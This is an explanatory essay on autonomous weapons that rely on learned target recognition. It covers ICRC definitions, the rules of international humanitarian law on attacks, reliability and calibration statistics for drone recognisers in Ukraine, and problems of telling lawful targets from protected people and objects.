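# Reliability and learned values of autonomous weapons that learn from data

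## Weapons that learn from data, and the law that governs attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Landmines fit this definition, as do the automatic guns that have guarded warships against missiles for decades. Designers of older weapons wrote the conditions for a strike as rules. Some recent drones instead use software fitted to large sets of example images, and what they fire at depends on what the software learned from those images. Software whose behaviour comes from data or rewards rather than written rules is called a learned system.

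International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, applies to these weapons as it does to all others. Its rules on attacks depend largely on what the attacker can expect to hit and harm, so whether anyone can say in advance what will trigger a weapon is a legal question as well as a technical one.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper for governments, the ICRC treats a weapon as autonomous if information from its surroundings triggers the strike. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a target profile, which is a general description of a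 target, such as the infrared signature of a type of armoured vehicle. Unlike someone who launches a guided missile at a chosen tank, the person who activates an autonomous weapon chooses only a profile, an area and a length of time, and will probably not know which object will match, or where or when.

Autonomy in other parts of a weapon does not count. A drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it can navigate without satellites, or because it can lock on to a vehicle its operator has already chosen and keep following it after the radio link fails. Decision-support software, which sifts surveillance data and proposes targets to military staff, also falls outside the definition because a person still decides on the strike. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treats this software as a separate concern, partly because people come to rely too heavily on its proposals.

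The United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. The wording that government experts agreed on at the 2026 Geneva talks is also similar, though it covers only lethal systems. In 2017 the British defence ministry used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The standard view has the opposite defect of being too broad, since it puts a landmine and an AI-guided drone in one class. But it leaves open whether any given weapon is acceptable, as a definition should.

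### From sensing to strike

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) breaks selecting and attacking a target into smaller steps. The weapon has to detect an object and classify it, which means assigning it to a category such as "truck" or "incoming rocket". It also has to track the object, which means following the same object while both the object and the weapon move. In the selection step, one of the tracked objects becomes the target. The last step is engagement, the use of force.

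A mine combines these steps into one, exploding when something above a certain weight presses on it. An air defence system in automatic mode, such as a close-in defence gun on a ship, is only somewhat more elaborate. As the ICRC describes it, sensors detect an approaching object, and the software fires the weapon if the object's speed and path lie within set ranges. An engineer can read such a profile and name the readings that will trigger the weapon.

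Learning can enter this chain in more than one place. The most common is classification, where a trained image recogniser replaces the written thresholds. A learned policy, which maps situations to actions, can control the weapon's movement or select from several possible targets. A language model can plan the whole chain.

### Training, labels and reward

A computer stores a photograph as a large grid of numbers. To train a recogniser, people collect many photographs and label each with what it shows. The program contains many adjustable numbers. It produces a label for a photograph, and a procedure then shifts those numbers slightly so that the right label would have scored higher. After enough repetitions, the program gives useful answers on photographs that were not used to train it. Each answer is a score, such as 94 per cent "pedestrian" in an example the ICRC takes from self-driving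 cars, and someone has to decide how high a score is high enough to act on.

The program learns to identify a pedestrian or a tank from whatever in the photographs went along with the label, without being given a definition of either. The ICRC gives the example of a recogniser trained on pictures of cats sitting on chairs, which may find cats only when they are on chairs, or may label a chair as a cat. A target profile learned in this way is a large set of fitted numbers. Its designers can list the categories they trained it on, but they cannot read the boundary of a category from those numbers, as they could if the profile were defined by a range of speeds.

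Policies are trained differently. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which scores how well things went. The program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and shifts towards those that raise the score, so it finds its behaviour by trial and error. In imitation learning, the program learns from recordings of skilled people to do what they did in similar situations. Their actions serve as the labels, so it learns their bad habits too. A policy can choose the wrong action even when the system has identified every object correctly.

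A language model is trained on text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it will write a plan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russian developers adapt freely downloadable models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. When such a model only advises military staff, it counts as decision support, not an autonomous weapon.

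### Frozen models and learning in use

Engineers usually end the training before they release a learned system. The released model is then frozen, so it treats the same picture the same way every time. A system can instead learn in use, so that data it receives after activation keep changing its behaviour. The ICRC cites a public chatbot that learned in use and was soon repeating extremist views, and notes that most civilian developers keep training and use separate because mixing them produces more errors.

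Retraining between missions differs from learning in use, though the two are easily confused. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that, according to CSIS, takes in images from the user's own drones, checks them, retrains the recognition networks and sends the new versions back out. Each drone still flies with a frozen model, but that model may have changed since the previous week, and what testers established about the old version may not hold for the new one. Attacks can also supply the training data. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports analysts' warnings that Russia has been sending jet-powered drones against Ukraine by day, when they are less effective, in order to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

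Some writers include learning during use in their definition of "autonomous". Lundgren and Wood object that this settles the argument by definition, because a weapon that can change its own behaviour in the field almost certainly cannot pass the testing that armed forces require before use. The objection seems right, and practice so far supports it, since the learned weapons that investigators have described in Ukraine all appear to use models that stay fixed during use.

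### What is in the field at the end of 2026

For a long time, the autonomous weapons in service were mostly defensive and rule-based. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey that found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met its definition of an autonomous weapon. They mainly shot down incoming missiles and rockets, at sea or around bases, and nearly all had a human supervisor who could step in.

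The war in Ukraine changed this in stages. The first was machine vision, which lets a drone store an image of a target its operator has chosen and home in on it even if the target moves or the link drops. This is lock-on, so it falls outside the definition. Neither side was using AI drones at scale when the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025, but the paper included a report of a Russian drone, flying in groups of up to six, that detected, classified and selected targets with no operator approving the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day. CSIS has since judged it likely that Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, because captured V2Us lack the parts an operator would need to control them and carry enough computing power to operate without one.

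The best-described case is the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting on what Ukrainian investigators found in the wrecks of an AI-equipped version. The drones had a camera and a small commercial Nvidia computer but no antenna. One of them killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and its computer held terrain images for navigation and code that, the investigators said, showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator sets a course to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone picks the object to hit when it arrives, perhaps a propane tank. All of this comes from one side in the war, although the reporters saw two similar wrecks themselves. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but the account of how the software chose its target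 is more of an inference.

The Molniya also shows that the definition is unclear at the edges. Russia's Lancet drone reportedly aims for weak points on a vehicle, and if a person chose the vehicle, few would call that target selection. The petrol station case is better read as target selection, because a petrol station contains many objects and people, and the operator left open which of them the drone would fly into. One could still argue that, as with the Lancet, the operator chose the target and the drone only chose where to hit it.

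The Molniya differs from a ship's defensive gun in almost every way. The gun's target profile is a range of speeds and paths that few civilian objects share, its crew can switch it off, and it works mostly over open water. The Molniya's target profile is a set of fitted numbers, and it flies over a city where no one can call it back. It is more like a mine than it seems, since a mine also can't be recalled and can kill whoever comes along. Unlike with a mine, though, people don't know exactly what will set it off.

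The number of such drones in flight is uncertain. Meduza writes of tests around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, but a Ukrainian news item from early July, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026), already reported mass use. According to Kryzhanivska, drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ukraine has also been testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in a trial in 2024. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Investigators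 have described image recognition in these drones, but have not described a reward-trained policy or a language model choosing the target in any of them.

### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants may no longer be attacked once they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at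 the time. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. Others, such as a hotel where troops are sleeping, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and can stop being so within the hour. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires that a person be presumed a civilian (Article 50) and that an object normally used for civilian purposes be presumed to be still in civilian use (Article 52).

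Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". The test depends on what could be foreseen at the time, and it covers indirect harm such as the effects of a damaged power supply.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, imposes duties of conduct. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

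The ban on indiscriminate weapons applies to the weapon itself, judged by how it performs in its normal or expected use. A weapon is unlawful if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Someone can still carry out an indiscriminate attack with a weapon that passes this test by using it in the wrong place. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation is likely to fail the test, because its users cannot foresee what it will do. This position is not settled law, because states disagree about how much existing law rules out.

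All these duties fall on people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that a human being decides to launch the weapon and remains answerable for whether the attack is lawful, however much of the process a machine carries out. Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that starts at activation, because no person can exercise judgement after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

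This is hard to satisfy with a drone that has no antenna, because its operator cannot suspend the attack when a bus pulls in at the petrol station. The ICRC does not accept the defence that the law requires only feasible precautions and that none are feasible after launch, because precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon still count. If a drone with a radio link could have carried out the attack and spared civilians, the rules may require the attacker to use it.

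## How reliable learned target recognition is

A commander who launches a drone with no radio link has to be satisfied beforehand that it will strike only lawful targets. That depends partly on how often the drone's recogniser is right. Arms makers, Ukrainian officials and the Pentagon have produced percentages, but most of the Ukrainian ones measure how often a drone reached an object that a person had already picked, rather than how often the recogniser was right.

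### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and robustness

Accuracy is the share of a recogniser's answers that are right on a given set of images. Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions, and a reliability figure means little without them. It depends on the camera, the computer and the motors as well as the recogniser. Calibration is how closely a recogniser's confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, if a recogniser is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change.

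A system can have one of these qualities and lack the others. If one vehicle in 100 on a road is military, a program that assigns every vehicle a 1 per cent chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. A recogniser that does very well on clear summer photographs and badly in fog is accurate on the photographs but not robust.

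A weapon can also reliably do something its user should not have wanted. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source they detect and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If such a missile destroys a civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed, and in the article's view the fault lies with whoever fired it into an area that contained both.

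### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

When a recogniser looks for military vehicles, its detection rate is the share of them that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct matters more to the people on the road, and it depends on both rates and on how common military vehicles are.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the roads of a region and 100 of them are military. The recogniser on a group of drones detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 49 per cent of its alarms are correct. The drones then move to a new region with the same mix of traffic, where the detection rate falls to 80 per cent and the false alarm rate rises to 5 per cent. The recogniser now raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones,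 so only about 14 per cent are correct. Most of this drop comes from the higher false alarm rate. If the detection rate had fallen to 80 per cent while the false alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, about 45 per cent of the alarms would still have been correct.

If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The last two rows below use the original recogniser and change only the traffic.

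| Setting | Military vehicles in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original region | 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| New region | 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Road at the front | 5,000 | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| Town far from the front | 10 | 95% | 1% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

A recogniser with an excellent record at the front, where half the traffic is military, can therefore be wrong about ten of every eleven vehicles it flags in a distant town, even if it reads images as well as before. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the original region the recogniser is right about 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles, or 99 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900.

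Published reports often give a percentage without specifying what it is a percentage of. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews, describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. It gives Zvook's false positive rate as 1.6 per cent. If this means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, nearly every alarm is real. If it means that Zvook mistakes 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds for a threat, most of its alarms could be false, since cars and birds are far more common than cruise missiles. The first interpretation is probably right, because Ukrainian crews now keep many radars switched off until Zvook raises an alert, and they would be unlikely to do that if most alerts were wrong.

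False alarms also persist in civilian systems that have far more data to learn from. Cummings (2026) finds that the largest group of self-driving car crashes involves possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle and is hit from behind. Such rear-end collisions make up half of the crashes involving self-driving cars, against about 30 per cent for human drivers. There is some evidence that shadows cause the false detections, and low sun may contribute, but nobody knows for certain.

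### What changes between training and use

The fall from 49 to 14 per cent in the example results from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which people use it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published the fullest treatment of this problem for weapons. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and in line with the data its designers used to develop and test it. These conditions are hard to meet in war. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the usual problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and a mismatch between development and use.

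Smoke that hides half of a vehicle makes the data incomplete, and a wet lens makes it poor. Neither image may look strange to a person, who can usually guess the hidden part of the vehicle. But if the smoke covers features that a recogniser learned to rely on, the recogniser's score changes.

Changes in season and light alter the whole image. Snow changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, and a low sun adds long shadows. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the hypothetical example of a camera trained in the glare of an American desert test range that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense urban surroundings among the conditions that degrade target recognition in Ukraine.

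Viewing angle matters because a recogniser does not have a general 3D model of an object that it could rotate. A tank looks like a low outline with a gun from the side, but roughly like a rectangle from directly above. A program trained on thousands of side views may do badly on overhead ones.

The objects also change. Burnt-out vehicles lose parts, and crews add parts to working ones. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes how soldiers in Ukraine covered turrets and hulls with netting, grates and welded cages, so that many armoured vehicles no longer look much like their pre-war photographs. New types also appear. According to CSIS, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound to retrain the software.

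More data would help with most of this, but the right data are hard to get. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy pilot, says that recognisers become brittle when their training images come mostly from one vantage point. Armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery and almost none from other angles, because nobody needed it before. They also can't film more of an enemy's missile launchers the way developers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians. One remedy is synthetic data, artificial images generated from real ones, but it adds only the kinds of variety its makers think to include.

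The war in Ukraine has made real footage much less scarce. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of it to train AI for drones. A collection of that size should improve detection of the vehicles that drones film most. It may reduce false alarms less, since crews presumably film suspected military targets much more often than ordinary town traffic. Many Ukrainian companies instead train small models on small datasets. They can run these models on cheap chips and retrain them quickly as conditions change. Quick retraining shortens the time a model is out of date, but the model will still be used in each new condition before its makers have data on it.

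An opponent can also cause the shift on purpose. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage, which confuse human operators as well as software. CSIS reports both that AI-based recognition counters decoys and camouflage and that they are among its most pressing problems. Each may be true at different times, since engineers retrain a recogniser on the current decoys and the other side then changes them. Some deceptions work only on machines. In a civilian experiment described by Popular Science, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object recogniser classified it as an iPod.

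### Whether users can learn a system's limits

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that autonomous weapons cannot be judged too unreliable in general, because a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. Soldiers already work with equipment that fails in some conditions. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine who clears the sand from it will get better results than a novice would in a laboratory. On this view, a competent user will also keep a weapon out of places where it performs badly.

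This is right about single scores, as the table above shows, but it assumes that users can find out where the weapon performs badly. Soldiers can see sand, and they know what it does to a rifle. Popular Science contrasts two errors by learned systems. In the first, testers know that a targeting camera can confuse trees with civilians, so soldiers can watch for the mistake. In the second, an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. If testing never included radiators, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the weapon has fired.

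Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns": people can be sure that some will happen but cannot say which. Spazian and colleagues add that testing cannot cover everything a complex system may meet in a complex environment. Users can reduce the number of surprises by narrowing the conditions of use, which may leave very few for a ship's gun over open water but many more for a drone over a city. In a video sales demonstration in October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company presented software that could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but the video also showed a tree and a person walking through a car park marked as identical targets.

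### When the confidence score is wrong

Shift would matter less if a recogniser's confidence reliably fell as conditions got worse, because the weapon could then hold its fire. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a failure of this kind to Defense One. The US Air Force first had an experimental program look for one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor with a slanting view. It then switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down, with several missiles to find. After the switch the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

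Simpson's figures were rough, the article doesn't give the number of test images, and recognisers have improved a great deal in five years. But the causes of the overconfidence are not limited to this program. A standard recogniser divides 100 per cent of its confidence among the categories in its training data, and it has no category for images unlike any it has seen. Training also keeps raising the right label's score after it is already the highest, which drives scores towards the extremes. Engineers can correct this by comparing scores with results on a further set of images and rescaling the scores to match. The correction is valid for images like those in the set.

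Calibration can fail even when every image looks familiar. Suppose engineers have calibrated a recogniser on a collection in which half the photographs show military vehicles. A score of 95 per cent then means odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is military. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, the odds before anyone looks at the picture are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the same score means odds of only 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 per cent. Engineers who know the mix of traffic can correct for this, but the users of a drone heading for an unfamiliar town may have to guess the mix.

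### Hitting the chosen object

The best-known figures from Ukraine concern guidance. According to CSIS, front-line operators said in interviews that small, cheap attack drones typically succeeded on only 10–15 per cent of flights, and that even very skilled pilots managed only 30–50 per cent. Flights fail because jamming or hills block the radio link and because moving vehicles are hard to hit. With software that flies the final approach after the operator has confirmed the target, the success rate rose from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. "Success" is a loose term here, since operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and do not count on it hitting a particular part of a tank.

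Other sources give similar figures for guided drones, though most have a stake in those figures. DroneXL (2026) reports that a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that puts the success rate of the Hornet, another Schmidt drone, above 80 per cent. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave the highest figure, up to 95 per cent, for an interceptor that hunts other drones. Its task is easier in one respect, because few things in the sky could be mistaken for an attack drone.

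The size of the improvement depends on the hit rate of manually controlled drones. An unnamed Ukrainian official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* said in 2024 that this rate had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, well above the general CSIS figure. A rise from there to 70 or 80 per cent is an improvement of about 1.4 to 2.7 times, whereas CSIS reports three to four times. The gain seems real in either case, and armed forces have acted on it. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for drones that strike supply routes further behind the front.

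Users have also reported many failures. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said that it had trouble following moving targets and that cameras on small drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. The cameras may have been different, or the companies that CSIS interviewed may have described their better results. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press found that the software did badly with vehicles on uneven ground.

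In The New York Times, Ukrainian technicians called AI-enhanced weapons brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This and the hit rates above could both be true, because a skilled pilot may well beat the software with a clear signal but has no control at all under jamming. The newspaper watched one attack on a warehouse where jammers had already defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. A Bumblebee lost its signal during the dive but still hit the building. Tests can also make the software look better than it is. When the company NORDA Dynamics showed its guidance module chasing a car, the drone closed in every time, but the test took place in daylight and the car was moving slowly, with no branches, power lines or other traffic in the way.

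### Choosing the right object

Guidance software follows whatever target it is given. In the NORDA test, the pilot turned the drone around, and the cursor briefly gave him the option to lock onto the van he was sitting in. In the warehouse attack, two soldiers had decided from drone imagery and a map that an enemy team was inside the building. The drone hit the wall, which counts as a success for the guidance, but it remained unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers.

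If software also chooses the target, better guidance does not make up for poor recognition. Suppose one drone is sent after each of 100 alarms from the recogniser whose alarms are correct 49 per cent of the time. With a hit rate of 75 per cent, the drones hit about 37 military vehicles and 38 civilian ones, and 25 miss. With a hit rate of 95 per cent, they hit about 47 military vehicles and 48 civilian ones, so the advertised success rate rises by 20 points while ten more civilian vehicles are destroyed.

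There are fewer figures on recognition than on guidance, and the results are worse. The Maven Smart System, American software that helps staff find and rank targets, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in poor conditions such as bad weather. Maven supports human decisions, so analysts can catch its mistakes, and the current version may do better. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives against targets in the open.

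Matviyuk's figure is a detection rate, and low detection alone mostly means wasted flights. The danger to civilians is determined by the false-alarm rate, which is missing from Matviyuk's figure, the Maven figures and the Ukrainian hit rates. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* gives a time of 2.2 seconds to detect Russian equipment, which measures speed.

Even so, target recognition is moving onto the drones themselves. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI on its long-range drones identifies military equipment from live video during the final approach (Euromaidan Press, 2026). CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on module that sorts objects into categories including infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. The civilian car category is useful, but soldiers also drive minivans, and whether a particular minivan is a lawful target depends on its legal status,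 which cannot be determined from its shape. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

A weapon can hit the wrong target even when no recogniser is involved. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. The missile seems to have hit the location it was given, and former officials blamed out-of-date information that people had supplied to Maven. Later reporting summarised by The Decoder also points to faulty target databases. Some targeting experts now hope that software could prevent such errors by checking targets against public maps and flagging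 anything odd for a person to review.

### Systems that abstain

The simplest safeguard is a score threshold, set by the designer, below which the recogniser gives no answer and the weapon does not strike. Suppose that a stricter threshold in the original region lowers the detection rate from 95 to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The recogniser then raises 70 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 88 per cent are correct, up from 49 per cent. It also misses 30 military vehicles instead of five. That may be a good trade for an army that has plenty of drones or takes its duties to civilians seriously.

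A confidence threshold helps only if mistakes score lower than correct answers, and in the Air Force test they did not. A program that reports 90 per cent confidence while being right 25 per cent of the time will pass any threshold up to 90 per cent. Taking several looks at the same vehicle has a similar weakness, because two frames of the same lorry in the same light tend to produce the same mistake, and then the second look adds almost nothing. If errors in the two looks were independent, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and about 99 per cent of alarms would be correct. Drones that use the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

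Engineers can add a separate check that compares each image with the training data and rejects those that look too different. This check works best on large changes, such as fog obscuring the camera's view. It is less likely to stop a strike on an unfamiliar civilian lorry that closely resembles a military one, because the lorry's image is similar to images in the training data.

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. The program returns a list of possible labels for each image, and engineers use held-out examples to make the lists just long enough to include the right label, say, 95 per cent of the time. The weapon would strike only if every label on the list were military. However, the guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, and under distribution shift they do not. The guarantee is also an average over all vehicles. On the road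 in the example, a program that always answered "civilian" would be right 99 per cent of the time and would miss every tank. Engineers can set the guarantee for civilian vehicles separately, but at 95 per cent it still permits a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent, the rate that left only 14 per cent of alarms correct in the new region. Where military vehicles are rare, the guarantee for civilian vehicles has to be far stricter to be useful, and the weapon will then decline to strike much more often.

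What happens after the weapon rejects a target matters as much as the threshold. A drone with a working link can send the image to its operator for a decision. One without an antenna, like the Molniya, cannot. If it also cannot fly home, its users lose it whether it strikes or not, so they have a reason to set the threshold low.

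## Distinction: telling lawful targets from protected people and objects

Even a recogniser that made no mistakes could send a weapon against unlawful targets. Suppose 40 buses use the roads near a front, and at any moment four of them are carrying troops. Those four are lawful targets while the troops are aboard, and the other 36 are civilian objects. A recogniser that identified buses perfectly would still flag a protected vehicle nine times out of ten.

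### The argument from status

Critics of autonomous weapons argue more generally from cases like this that matching a target profile does not establish that a target is lawful. The profile describes only how things appear to a sensor, while the rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Whether a person or object qualifies often depends on conduct, intention, or what people are using the object for at the time.

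The claim about legal status is slightly too strict. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker who could not reasonably have known that a soldier was unconscious has not broken it. Wood (2026) explains the wider principle in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons against arguments of this kind. Under the Rendulic rule, named after a war crimes case that followed the Second World War, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. With an autonomous weapon, the commander decides before activation, so the test is whether the commander had good grounds to expect that anything matching the profile would be a lawful target when the weapon struck. The ICRC similarly holds that these weapons may be used only against types of target whose legal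 classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike.

The claim about appearance also needs qualifying, because a profile can include speed, movement and radio signals, and a model trained on video might learn to recognise some kinds of conduct. But no model can recover what the sensor never recorded, such as who was on the bus an hour ago. So the argument rules out more for some targets than for others.

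### Missiles, tanks and buses

A missile in flight is the easiest case for distinction. Almost no civilian object flies toward a warship as fast as a missile, and the missile's status as a lawful target will not change before the ship's gun fires, so any remaining errors are errors of recognition. Wood makes the same argument about military aircraft, which he says fly far faster than airliners and carry electronic identification. That is true of fighters, but not of every military transport plane.

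A tank is a military objective by nature. The ICRC puts weapons, military radars, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships in the same class. A tank's status does not depend on what its crew did recently, but it can change in unusual circumstances, because the law also requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage. Destroying a tank on display outside a museum, for example, offers none. If the crew of an enemy tank have climbed out to surrender, an attacker may still destroy the tank but may not attack the crew.

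With tanks, the more common problem is that other objects also match the target profile. Some anti-tank weapons search for particular engine sounds or ground vibrations, and Wood points out that construction and farm machinery can set them off. In these cases the weapon misidentifies the object, so a better sensor or more training data can reduce the error.

Neither would help with the bus, which becomes a military objective only through its use. In a parallel example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so. If a drone takes off while troops are on the bus and arrives an hour after they got off, the bus is civilian again but looks the same. The Protocol's presumption of civilian use makes this even harder for the attacker. The ICRC also describes a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers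 have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it.

These cases are common in Ukraine, where both armies have run short of military vehicles. According to Wood, they have used civilian ones to carry supplies, evacuate casualties and bring up assault troops. A van might carry ammunition in the morning and wounded soldiers in the afternoon, when the law may protect it as medical transport. Wood argues that armies which regularly use civilian vehicles this way have to mark them. Marks would make a vehicle's use visible to a camera, but they would help only if someone removed them when the vehicle went back to its owner.

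An object can also become a military objective because of its purpose, meaning its intended future use. An example is a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, where the evidence is in the enemy's plans.

The weakness comes from sending out a weapon with only a general description of buses and letting it strike whatever fits, not from a limit on machines in general. A surveillance system that had followed the bus all day could have recorded where the troops got off, and a person looking at a single photograph of the bus would have no more information than the drone.

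### Armed civilians and wounded soldiers

In a war between regular armies, lawful targets can be identified largely by their uniforms. Wood argues that a weapon has to recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier would in the same situation, and that machines can already do this. He cites a think-tank report from 2016 and a law article from 2020, but gives no error rates. Even perfect recognition of uniforms would not be enough, because soldiers who are unconscious or surrendering are protected but still in uniform.

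An armed farmer presents the opposite problem, since he has a weapon but no uniform. In many civil wars civilians carry guns to protect themselves, so a rifle does not show that its owner is a fighter. Wood proposes holding fire until the person does something violent that amounts to taking a direct part in the fighting. Software would check whether the person is armed and aiming at soldiers or protected people. This rule would spare many lawful targets. Lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay roadside bombs may all be taking a direct part, but a camera may not show it. Sparing them puts the attacking army at a disadvantage, but the rule protects most armed civilians.

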